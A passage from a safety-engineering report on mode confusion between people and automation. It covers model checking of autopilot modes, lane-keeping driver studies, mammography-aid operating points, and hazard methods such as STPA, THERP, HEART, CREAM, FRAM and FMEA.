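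If a chime sounded when the camera lost the lane markings, a driver who heard it and knew what it meant would recognize that the system had changed mode. This would prevent the dangerous mismatch between the system's actual mode and the mode he believes it is in after the markings are lost.

### Searching every path

Real systems have too many states to check this way by hand. Ten components with three states each can be in 59,049 combinations of states, even before the analyst adds the user's beliefs. Model checking automates the search. The analyst describes the system and the user's mental model as state machines and specifies the condition that should always hold. A program then tries the events in every order until it finds a state that breaks the condition or has covered all the reachable states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

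Rushby (2002) demonstrated this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* with an incident from a NASA simulator study. A crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function, and the aircraft began to climb. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and, as designed, disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the capture function was no longer armed, the aircraft kept climbing. It went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain stepped in. The only sign of this vulnerability had been a small display window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

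Rushby used a simple model of the pilot's beliefs, in which the capture function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain: arming the function, approaching the altitude, and selecting a rate of climb.

Rushby already knew about that problem when he wrote the model, so finding it again was a weak test. The later results are more impressive. When he applied a repair that Leveson and a colleague had proposed after examining the design by hand, the program found that it introduced a new surprise. He corrected that, and the program found another, in which pressing the capture button a second time would not stop the aircraft from levelling off. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. A team that adds a control to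 an FMEA table has no comparable way to check what else the control changes.

Rushby compares the method with simulator tests, in which a test pilot is more realistic than a state machine but can fly only a few of the possible sequences. The program covers all of them, but in a simplified model of the world. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with computer simulation to draw on the strengths of both in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

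*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applied the method to drivers. It found 23 transitions ambiguous enough that systems built to the same specification could behave differently. Another check found 52 transitions where the interface gives the driver ambiguous information. Someone still has to judge which of these would confuse a real driver.

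The analyst also has to supply the mental model. If the analyst assumes that the driver knows about the silent drop to standby, the program will find no mismatch. Turning the instruction manual into a state machine and comparing it with the system, as Rushby suggests, partly solves this problem. If the manual omits the transition, the program will find the gap without anyone having to guess what drivers believe.

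Rushby's method doesn't account for whether the user is paying attention. He did model a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any time, and added a light that showed whether it was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, her beliefs were correct whenever she acted, which Rushby considered sufficient. Checking before each action doesn't work for lane-keeping, because the driver's error is to do nothing, so he takes no action that would prompt him to check the display.

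### The row in the table

A use-related FMEA of the lane-keeping system would probably contain the row "driver fails to take over". The row is correct and its severity would be high, but it describes only the last event, and a team could easily assume that the driver was distracted. Tracing the events that led to the failure produces a different row.

| Column | First version | After tracing the path |
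|---|---|---|
| User task | Supervise the car | Notice that lane-keeping has gone to standby |
| Possible use error | Fails to take over | Believes lane-keeping is active when it is on standby |
| Risk control | Camera that detects inattention | Sound and vibration when steering stops |
| Validation method | Measure how quickly drivers respond to a warning | Remove the lane markings without warning and see whether drivers notice |

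The control in the first version would not help this driver, because he is already looking at the road. The test would not expose the problem either, since its warning gives him the information he lacks.

The second row fits the table, but it is hard to identify because no step leading to it is a mistake. The driver pressed the right button, the camera correctly signaled that it detected no markings, and the software went to standby as designed. In an FMEA, analysts consider one failure at a time, and this sequence contains none until the car starts to drift.

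*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a textbook on human error, also describes mode errors as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. In *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, Hora de Carvalho (2024) summarises a taxonomy that separates breakdowns between people and automation from component failures, failures of interacting systems, and human or organisational slips. An FMEA of parts covers component failures and a table of use errors covers many of the slips, but a team that prepares both can still miss breakdowns between people and automation.

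### What drivers know about their cars

Cars increasingly offer several levels of automation. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering society, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, drivers can do something else until the car alerts them to take over.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), 16 people drove a car with both levels of automation for about 45 minutes on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Participants received an explanation of both systems beforehand.

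| Observation | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The paper gives two different figures for the number of drivers who tried to switch on Level 3. Some of these observations are also not clear cases of mode confusion. A driver who lets go of the wheel in Level 2 may think the car is in Level 3, or may be testing what Level 2 can do. Keeping hold of the wheel in Level 3 is harmless and may just be a habit. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions the common practice of inferring mode awareness from whether behaviour suits the active mode. A driver can do the right thing for the wrong reason, as one of Sarter and Woods's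 pilots did.

The drivers who were unsure after a takeover request are the clearest examples. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. All three cases occurred at the driver's first takeover request, so people may learn this transition quickly. However, an earlier survey by Kim found that drivers would rather go straight from Level 3 to manual driving. No transition will match every driver's expectations, but drivers can learn it more easily if the car always makes the same one.

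*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), a second analysis of the same drives, examined whether a better display would prevent the errors. Each participant used an older display and a new one that stated the driver's responsibilities more explicitly. Errors occurred with both, and the paper attributes them to drivers' preconceptions about what automation can do.

Preconceptions probably matter, but the display may matter too. Drivers tried to switch on Level 3 at the wrong time 16 times with the older display and 3 times with the new one. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to trial and error, because neither display explained why Level 3 was unavailable. With 16 people, the study can't settle the question.

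Some drivers don't know which driver-assistance systems their cars have. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models that came standard with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Of these owners, 17.1% thought their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% thought it lacked lane-keeping. Since every car in the sample was supposed to have both systems, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a system that isn't there.

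Displays don't always prevent mode confusion. In an experiment by the IIHS, the insurers' research group, people looked at the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. According to *IIHS Report*, an article in the trade publication NOLN, almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed, but most of those without training struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. People seem to notice a change in what a system is doing more readily than they notice that a function is inactive.

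The same action can also have different effects in different cars. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that systems from Ford and Nissan stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction within the lane, but those from General Motors and Tesla stop centring the car. Someone who switches from a Nissan to a Tesla could correct the steering and then relax, wrongly assuming that the system is still centring the car. An analyst could look for such problems by pairing a mental model of one car with the state machine of the other, a method Rushby proposed for pilots who change aircraft.

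Pilots receive training when they change aircraft. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* notes that drivers need no retraining to use new automation. Drivers may also have only seconds to respond to a problem, compared with several minutes for a pilot.

### Rules for displays and takeover requests

In countries that apply UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, lane-keeping assistance must give a visual signal when it is active and when it is on standby. A small symbol that turns from green to grey could arguably meet this requirement, although the regulation also requires the car to inform the driver clearly when the system is temporarily unavailable.

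UN Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane-keeping, is stricter. A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration and become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop by itself. When the driver switches Level 3 off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. The two Swedish drivers who expected to return to Level 2 would therefore have been wrong in any compliant car.

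The United States has relied more on recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the country, according to Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Recalls More Than 2 Million Vehicles* (2023). The recall concerned Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists several kinds of misuse, including failing to recognise that the feature "is canceled or not engaged". "Misuse" is an odd word for this failure because it is unintentional. *Tesla Recalls Over 2 Million Cars Equipped With Autopilot* reports that the remedy was a software update, which included more prominent visual alerts and a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, depending on the car's hardware.

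*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK government review of research on Level 2 systems, recommends feedback through more than one sense. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that drivers will notice a mode change. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study in which drivers failed to notice that they had switched the automation off, even though the car gave both a visual and an audible signal.

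### Modes that nobody designed

A car can alert the driver to a mode change only if its software has detected the change, but machine-learning products can change in ways that matter to users without their software changing state.

Lane-keeping is unreliable in rain, on sharp bends and where lanes merge, according to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025). In these conditions the system may still be active and show a green symbol, even though the camera is detecting the lane in the wrong place. For the driver, "active in heavy rain" is effectively a different mode from "active in dry weather". *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, distinguishes misidentifying the current mode from not understanding how it behaves. A driver in heavy rain could correctly identify the mode but not understand how it behaves in those conditions.

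An extreme case of mode confusion is a silent failure, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) define in *From Awareness to Intent* as automation that keeps operating on a wrong picture of the world without prompting the driver to take over. In an experiment by Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after a silent failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 115 metres in 3.7 seconds and 265 metres in 8.5 seconds.

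In another simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers had warned participants that system errors might cause a collision. Drivers on an ordinary commute may well be less prepared.

The paired machines would not reveal a silent failure, because the system is active and the driver believes it is active. The analyst has to split "active" into two states, such as "active and tracking the lane" and "active but wrong about the lane". A designer can also add a monitor that switches the system to standby when the camera's output looks doubtful, so that the car can announce a mode that was previously hidden. But a very sensitive monitor would switch to standby often, and the driver could lose track of the mode at each change.

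*Operating points.* The lead radiologist can change the mammography aid's operating point without any visible change on her colleagues' screens. In the first section's example, the software marked 59 of 1,000 scans and missed one of the 10 tumours, so one of the 941 unmarked scans showed a tumour. If she raises the operating point to reduce false marks, the software might mark only 21 scans and miss four tumours. Four of the 979 unmarked scans would then show a tumour, almost four times the earlier rate. An unmarked scan would look the same as before but be weaker evidence that the patient is healthy.

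Sarter and Woods noted a similar problem in cockpits, where one person can change the automation without the other's consent. The problem is worse for the radiologists, because someone they have never met may have made the change months earlier. Showing the current setting and the date of the last change on every screen would be an inexpensive control.

A software update can change how a system behaves while the user's mental model stays the same. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 29 people each borrowed a 2017 Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. Over the three years of the study, two updates changed the lane centring and the attention reminders, so the researchers had to analyse the drivers in three groups. Someone who owned such a car throughout those years would have experienced all three versions, perhaps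 without realising it. Tesla's remedy also had this side effect, because its simpler way to switch Autosteer on was new to people who had learned the old one.

Medical software can skip part of its work without making this obvious, as when the mammography aid fails to analyse an image. If this happened to one image in 200, independently of the others, and each patient had four images, about 2% of patients would have at least one unanalysed image. An aid could also switch to a simpler model, for example when a patient's earlier images are missing, and still draw its outlines in the same style.

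Figures on the model's accuracy may not include skipped images, because these never reach the model and a test of the model alone can't count them as errors. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA uses "model" only for the mathematical construct that produces an output and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. The manufacturer has to test the whole device, including with images that arrive late, damaged or in the wrong format.

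### Listing states before tasks

A team can find many of these problems without a model checker if it lists the system's states before listing the user's tasks. For the lane-keeping system, the team would compare each actual state with each state the driver might believe the system is in.

| Actual state | Driver believes "off" | Driver believes "standby" | Driver believes "active" |
|---|---|---|---|
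| Off | Correct | Waits for help that won't come | Nobody is steering |
| Standby | Surprised when steering starts | Correct | Nobody is steering |
| Active | May fight the steering | May fight the steering | Correct |

Each mismatch is a possible use error, and the two marked "nobody is steering" clearly need rows in the FMEA. The list also shows a case missing from the small state machine, in which a driver switches the system off by accident, as three of the Swedish drivers did, and believes it is still active.

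The team can then ask who or what causes each transition and what the user sees or hears. Lane-keeping's drop from active to standby stands out because the driver doesn't cause it and only a small symbol changes. The team would also find the unanalysed mammogram, the adjusted operating point and the fallback model this way, provided that someone who knows the software helps to draw up the list.

The list is less useful when the problem lies in the order of events. Rushby's autopilot has four modes for controlling the climb and a capture function that is either armed or not, so a team could easily list all eight combinations. But climbing with the capture function disarmed is a normal state that pilots sometimes choose, so its row would look harmless. The team might note that a pilot could wrongly believe the function was armed, then dismiss this as unlikely because the pilot has to arm it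 himself. The team would have to follow the sequence of events to see how a careful pilot could make this mistake.

The team will leave performance limits off the list if it copies the states from the software's specification. It can add them from test results, with entries such as "active in heavy rain" or "active where lanes merge". For each of these entries, the team would record that the driver sees the same green symbol.

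## Hazard analyses that start from control, context or human reliability

From a list of states, an analyst can see that a driver could believe lane-keeping is active when it is on standby, but not how the driver came to believe this, how often drivers make the mistake or why a busy day might make it more likely. Analysts in other industries have methods for each of these problems. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from who controls what, human reliability analysis from how often people fail at similar tasks, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) from how work normally varies.

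### The control loop

Nancy Leveson developed STPA in the late 2000s. Its premise is that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) supports this view by arguing that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on an incomplete account of how accidents happen.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes a basic control loop in which a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a model of the process, which for a human controller means the person's beliefs. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists people, teams and computer programs among the possible controllers, so the driver and the lane-keeping system can appear in the same diagram.

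For the lane-keeping system, the analysis has four steps:

1. Name the loss to avoid and the hazard that could lead to it. Here, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a moving car that nobody is steering.
2. Draw the control structure. The driver can switch lane-keeping on or off and can turn the wheel himself. Lane-keeping also steers the car. The driver's feedback consists of the symbol on the dashboard, the view of the road and the feel of the wheel.
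3. List the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe control action.

In the third step, the analyst goes through four standard ways for an action to go wrong. For the driver's steering, the result might look like this:

| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Driver doesn't steer when lane-keeping is on standby and the car is drifting |
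| Provided | Driver fights a correct movement by the system and leaves the lane |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Driver steers only after the car has crossed the line |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Driver corrects the steering, then lets go while the system is still on standby |

A team using SHERPA's guidewords could also have identified an omitted or mistimed action, but an unsafe control action has to include the circumstances that make it unsafe. Leaving the wheel alone is correct while lane-keeping is active but dangerous once it drops to standby, and the first row of the table records this difference. Including the circumstances makes it easier to describe a driver who repeats an action that was safe a minute earlier.

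### Why doing nothing seemed right

The original version of STPA was less helpful with the fourth step when the controller was a person. France (2017) noted in her MIT thesis that STPA made analysts consider how system conditions lead to errors but gave them little guidance on why people behave as they do. She proposed an extension called Engineering for Humans, meant to explain why an unsafe action may seem appropriate at the time. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the extension to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident.

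General Motors and MIT tried the extension on a system that parks a car automatically. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, start from a driver who doesn't brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. They then consider three types of wrong belief: about the system's state, about how it behaves and about the environment. For each one, the analyst asks how the driver could have acquired it. The same questions produce these scenarios for the driver at the roadworks:

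| Type of belief | What the driver might wrongly believe | How he might have come to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Lane-keeping is active | He missed the change of symbol, or saw it and didn't know what grey meant |
| Behaviour | Lane-keeping will follow the temporary markings | It followed them at the last roadworks |
| Environment | The lane continues straight ahead | A lorry is hiding the bend |

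The explanations lead to different remedies. A chime would help a driver who missed the symbol change. It would help much less if the driver noticed the change but misunderstood it, and not at all if the driver correctly thinks the system is active but expects too much of it.

Green and colleagues also consider why drivers whose beliefs are all correct might still not brake, which an analyst who looked only for misunderstandings would miss. A driver may know that the parking system is on, that it hasn't reacted and that there is an obstacle ahead, but not realise that he can brake while the system is on. He may also try to switch the system off instead, or give it another moment to react.

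A person can also know that they don't know something. Green and colleagues point out that a driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian is in the way may check, whereas one who is sure there isn't probably won't. This suggests that a "lane uncertain" symbol on a lane-keeping display could be useful even if it came on too often to justify a takeover request.

The three types of belief also apply to the mammography aid. A radiologist may sign a normal report because she believes that the aid has analysed all four images (state), that it would have marked any tumour (behaviour) or that this patient is healthy (environment). Her belief about the aid's behaviour is a form of automation bias and could come from misreading a confidence score. The analyst can therefore use the extension's same questions for all three failures in the preceding sections, but still has to think of the particular wrong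 belief.

Drawing the control structure can reveal problems further from the user. The lead radiologist controls the aid by setting its operating point, so she needs feedback on both false marks and unmarked tumours. Her colleagues will tell her about false marks, because they see them all day. Nobody will tell her about unmarked tumours unless the hospital matches later cancer diagnoses with old mammograms. She will therefore tend to hear only reasons to raise the operating point. A table of use errors lists her task and her colleagues' tasks in separate rows, and the missing feedback isn't an error in either.

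### From a belief to a test

STPA's scenarios can be turned into tests fairly directly. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* describes how, using a self-driving prototype with a safety driver on board. The unsafe control action is that the safety driver brakes too late when approaching a roundabout, while the automation is off. The analysis works backwards from there:

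- The driver believes the automation is on, will slow the car down and still has plenty of distance.
- He believes it is on because he relies on the display.
- The display is wrong because it updates late.

The tester then delays the display as the car nears a roundabout and watches what the driver does. The driver passes only if he avoids the wrong beliefs and doesn't rely on the display to tell whether the automation is on.

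For lane-keeping, a tester on a closed track could delay the change from green to grey. This is a tougher test than removing the lane markings, because the driver's feedback is wrong as well as easy to miss. It is also harder to score, because the tester can't observe what the driver believes and has to infer it from the driver's actions or ask afterwards. The answer may be misleading, since some of Sarter and Woods's pilots could describe the right mode after acting on the wrong one.

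### More automation, as many human errors

Green and colleagues counted the unsafe control actions for four versions of the parking system. The computer steers in all four. The second version adds braking, the third adds gear changes and acceleration, and the fourth adds monitoring for obstacles.

| Computer's tasks | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 |
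| Steering and braking | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| All driving controls | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All controls and watching for obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The driver's total hardly changes as the computer takes over more of the work, and it rises slightly in the version where the computer does everything. A team that lists "automate the task" as a risk control may therefore be wrong to expect human errors to disappear.

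The totals also don't show how much changed. When the computer took over the gears and accelerator in the third version, 11 of the driver's unsafe control actions from the second version disappeared, 8 new ones appeared and 30 remained, so a manufacturer that adds a function can't simply delete a few rows from its table.

None of this shows that the most automated version is the most dangerous, because each unsafe control action counts once, regardless of how often it would happen, if at all.

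### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error, which STPA does not. Its weakness, according to *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework*, is that it rarely links directly to hazards in the wider system.

The best-known human reliability method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. The analyst divides a job into steps and looks up a base error rate for each. For example, the handbook gives 0.1 as the chance that someone doing a routine check with written materials fails to notice a colleague's mistake. The analyst then adjusts the rates for performance-shaping factors, such as stress and inexperience, and combines them in a tree of possible outcomes.

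THERP's most relevant feature here is how it treats dependence, the effect of one failure on the chance of the next. It gives five formulas for the chance that a person fails at a task after an earlier failure, based on N, the chance that they fail when nothing has gone wrong before.

Suppose two radiologists read every mammogram and each, working alone, would miss 10% of tumours, so N = 0.1. Of 1,000 tumours, the first radiologist misses 100. The table shows how many of these the second also misses.

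| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the colleague misses it too | Tumours both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | About 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 23 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

A team that assumes independence expects 10 missed tumours. If the colleague sees the same software output, or knows that someone has already called the image normal, the true figure could easily be several times higher. Under high dependence, even a colleague who never missed a tumour when reading alone (N = 0) would miss half of the 100 that the first reader missed, so better training would only reduce the total from 55 to 50. The hospital would gain more by making the readings more independent, for example by hiding the software's output from one radiologist.

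Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for successive human errors, but an analyst could try treating the model's error as the earlier failure. Two experiments from the section on automation bias allow a rough check of this, because each measured how often people made the same error as the model when its output was hidden and when it was visible.

| Experiment | Error rate with output hidden (N) | Moderate dependence predicts | High dependence predicts | Error rate with output visible |
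|---|---|---|---|---|
| British breast-screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 29% | 39% | 65% | 61% |
| Family doctors in Madrid, wrong AI diagnoses | 40% | 49% | 70% | 57% |

Both results fall between moderate and high dependence, with the screening result close to high. The experiments were small, and the difference in Madrid could have been due to chance, so they are far from a validation. But they suggest that a team with no data of its own should start by assuming high dependence rather than none.

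The weak point is that an analyst must judge the level of dependence from factors such as how close the two tasks are in time and place and how similar the people are. THERP's guidance dates from long before persuasive software, and moving from moderate to high dependence more than doubles the number of tumours both radiologists miss.

### HEART and CREAM

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use. Williams developed it in the 1980s. The analyst picks one of a few generic task types, each with a base error rate P₀, then identifies the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect E, and the analyst judges what proportion A of that effect applies:

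P = P₀ × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Suppose a team treats looking at an outlined area as a fairly simple task that people do quickly or with little attention, for which P₀ is 0.09. Shortage of time can multiply the error rate by up to 11, and the team thinks a tenth of that effect applies. Inexperience can multiply it by up to 3, and the team applies half. The estimate is:

P = 0.09 × [(11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] × [(3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.09 × 2 × 2 = 0.36

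A colleague who thinks two-tenths of the time-pressure effect applies would get 0.54. Neither estimate is based on measurement, but the calculation is still useful for comparing remedies, because removing the time pressure would halve the first estimate whatever the true base rate is.

One of HEART's task types is easy to misapply to AI. It covers people who respond to a system's command with help from an automated supervisor, and its error rate is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. It doesn't fit a radiologist using a reading aid, because the description requires the automation to interpret the situation accurately, and the analyst is studying what happens when it doesn't.

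CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, puts more weight on context. In Hollnagel's basic version, published in 1998, the analyst rates nine conditions, including training, available time, working hours and the quality of the interface. The balance of good and bad ratings indicates how much control the person has over the work. Someone in "tactical" control follows a known procedure and has an error probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The range is 0.01 to 0.5 for "opportunistic" control, in which the person reacts to whatever stands out.

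A radiologist might work tactically on a quiet morning and opportunistically at the end of a long list, when the software's outlines draw the most attention. CREAM captures this change even though the task, the software and the radiologist are the same. But the failure probability ranges for the two modes overlap, and the opportunistic range is too wide to show whether a new screen design has helped.

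In the 1990s, Kirwan and colleagues compared estimates from THERP, HEART and a related method with known error rates. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10. That may be accurate enough to separate a common error from a very rare one, but if the true miss rate is 5%, an estimate within a factor of 10 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Most of the acceptance rates in the section on automation bias would fall in that range.

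The data behind human reliability analysis are also old and come largely from industrial control rooms, where instruments can fail but don't give fluent, plausible and wrong advice. A manufacturer that can show 20 radiologists wrong outputs from its aid should use their results instead. Human reliability analysis is more useful when there is no prototype to test or the error is too rare to observe.

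### When every variation is normal

STPA and THERP both describe how control or performance breaks down. Hollnagel instead based FRAM on the premise that accidents and successes come from the same everyday adjustments. People work faster when they are behind and skip steps that rarely matter, which usually keeps the work going. But an accident can occur when several ordinary variations coincide.

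To apply FRAM, the analyst first describes what people and machines do as a set of functions, each with six aspects. For the mammography aid, one function might be "read the images with the outlines shown":

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The exam appears on the radiologist's list |
| Output | What it produces | A decision about each area |
| Precondition | What has to be true beforehand | The aid has finished analysing the images |
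| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A radiologist, a screen and earlier images |
| Control | What guides it | The hospital's reading procedure |
| Time | What limits its timing | A target for the number of exams per session |

The analyst then links the functions, since the output of one is often the precondition or input of another. Next, the analyst finds out how each output varies in practice, for example by being early, late or imprecise, and traces how these variations could combine. Finally, the team looks for ways to monitor or dampen the variation.

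Suppose the aid takes 3 minutes to analyse an exam. Exams normally arrive every 5 minutes, so the outlines are ready long before anyone looks. One morning the hospital's network slows down and then delivers ten exams at once. The aid needs 30 minutes to analyse them all. A radiologist who is behind on her target takes 2 minutes for each exam and opens the tenth after 18 minutes, 12 minutes before the aid will finish it. She sees no outlines, assumes the aid found nothing and signs the report.

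The network recovered, the aid worked at its normal speed and the radiologist worked only a little faster than usual. An FMEA team could have listed "image not analysed", but it would probably have had a rejected or missing image in mind and might have chosen an error message as the control. That control would not work here because the aid has no error to report. The aid needs to show "analysis in progress" and perhaps block the signature until the analysis is finished.

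FRAM depends heavily on knowing how people actually work. An analyst who copies the functions from the manual will find only the variation its writer imagined, so the team has to watch radiologists on busy days and ask what they do when the list is long. The number of ways these variations can combine also grows quickly with each added function, and FRAM has no standard score for choosing among the combinations. For a simple product with one user, FRAM is probably more work than it is worth.

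### Failure modes for each exchange

For teams that want some of this without giving up their list of failures, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a compromise in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They draw the person's and the machine's work as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark every point where information or a command passes between them. The analyst examines each exchange using two "lenses", or sets of standard questions, then traces the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

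One lens concerns the machine's behaviour. Applied to the moment when the radiologist sees the mammography aid's output, it might produce this list:

| Property | Question about the output | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is it acceptable? | One tumour in ten has no mark |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the unmarked tumours are in dense breasts |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | A written summary changes each time the aid generates it |
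| Stability | Can a small change in the input have a large effect? | An outline vanishes when the score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A score of 0.9 appears without an explanation |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the system's limits? | An image with a breast implant gets ordinary-looking but poor outlines |

Asking the question about stability reveals an error that isn't in the earlier tables. If the aid outlined an area last year but doesn't this year, a radiologist could conclude that the area has improved, when its score has only dropped slightly, from just above the operating point to just below it.

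The other lens concerns the user's intent and covers use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Larwood and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary air traffic controller whose AI recommends a new landing sequence that he can't understand in time. He might start to ignore the AI altogether, which is disuse, or follow its recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. The single failure "output not understandable in time" can therefore lead to opposite errors, and a team that listed only over-reliance would miss the disuse.

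"Misuse" is broader here than "abnormal use" in the medical standards, because it can include a controller acting in good faith under pressure. A team that uses both vocabularies should write down which one it means.

This approach suits a team that already knows FMEA, and the team can start from a diagram of the exchanges before there is a prototype. Larwood and colleagues present it as an addition to human-factors and safety engineering rather than a replacement, and they don't specify a method for tracing failures. Their one invented example shows that the lenses can generate plausible failures, but not that using them reveals more than a good FMEA team would find without them.

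### FMEA and STPA on the same product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of FMEA and STPA for a machine-learning product. They analysed software that generates images from text, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who had developed or evaluated such models. The lead author did an FMEA and an STPA on each of three parts of the product's life, taking 10 to 12 hours per analysis, and three colleagues commented on the results.

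The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes one study that used both methods, a 2016 paper by Pawlicki and colleagues on radiosurgery, which treats a small target with precisely aimed radiation.

| Subject | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data for the image generator | 22 failure modes | 22 unsafe control actions |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 failure modes | 16 unsafe control actions |
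| An artist's use of the product | 11 failure modes | 9 unsafe control actions |
| Radiosurgery | 132 failure modes | 83 unsafe control actions, with 472 causal scenarios |

The radiosurgery totals are a poor basis for comparing FMEA with STPA. FMEA's failure modes outnumbered STPA's unsafe control actions by 59%, but STPA's causal scenarios outnumbered FMEA's failure modes by more than three to one. Neither comparison is clearly right, because an FMEA row usually contains both a failure and its cause.

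The number of items also depends on how finely the team divides the work. Several STPA studies have examined Ethos, a radiotherapy system that adjusts the treatment plan to a scan taken on the day. One in 2022 listed 119 unsafe control actions and another in 2024 listed 18. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, listed 496. They identified 119 control actions and asked four questions about each, for a total of 476 questions. The number of unsafe control actions they listed therefore reflects the number of questions they asked at least as much as the dangers of the machine.

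The content of the lists is more informative. In the image-generator study, both methods found a problem that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed elsewhere: a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. The FMEA covered the data-processing steps, none of which involved communication between teams.

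FMEA was also weak at explaining people's choices. One row concerns an artist who selects an image that could harm the audience. The listed causes are filters that didn't work as desired and problems in training the model, with no reason given for the artist's choice. The analyst could have added one without changing methods.

STPA doesn't guarantee a deeper explanation either. Foote and colleagues sorted the causes of the unsafe control actions they identified into standard categories, and the three most common were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor or missing training (15.9%). These categories, along with another called "complacency", are close to the labels investigators used when they blamed the user. The most common remedy was to require trained staff. The team did not use France's questions about beliefs, which might have helped them find what in the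 system made people rush or feel safe.

Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar. That system acts mostly by itself, so STPA may have had fewer chances to find problems between a person and a machine. Foote and colleagues, citing the radiosurgery study, say nobody should expect the two methods to give the same results.

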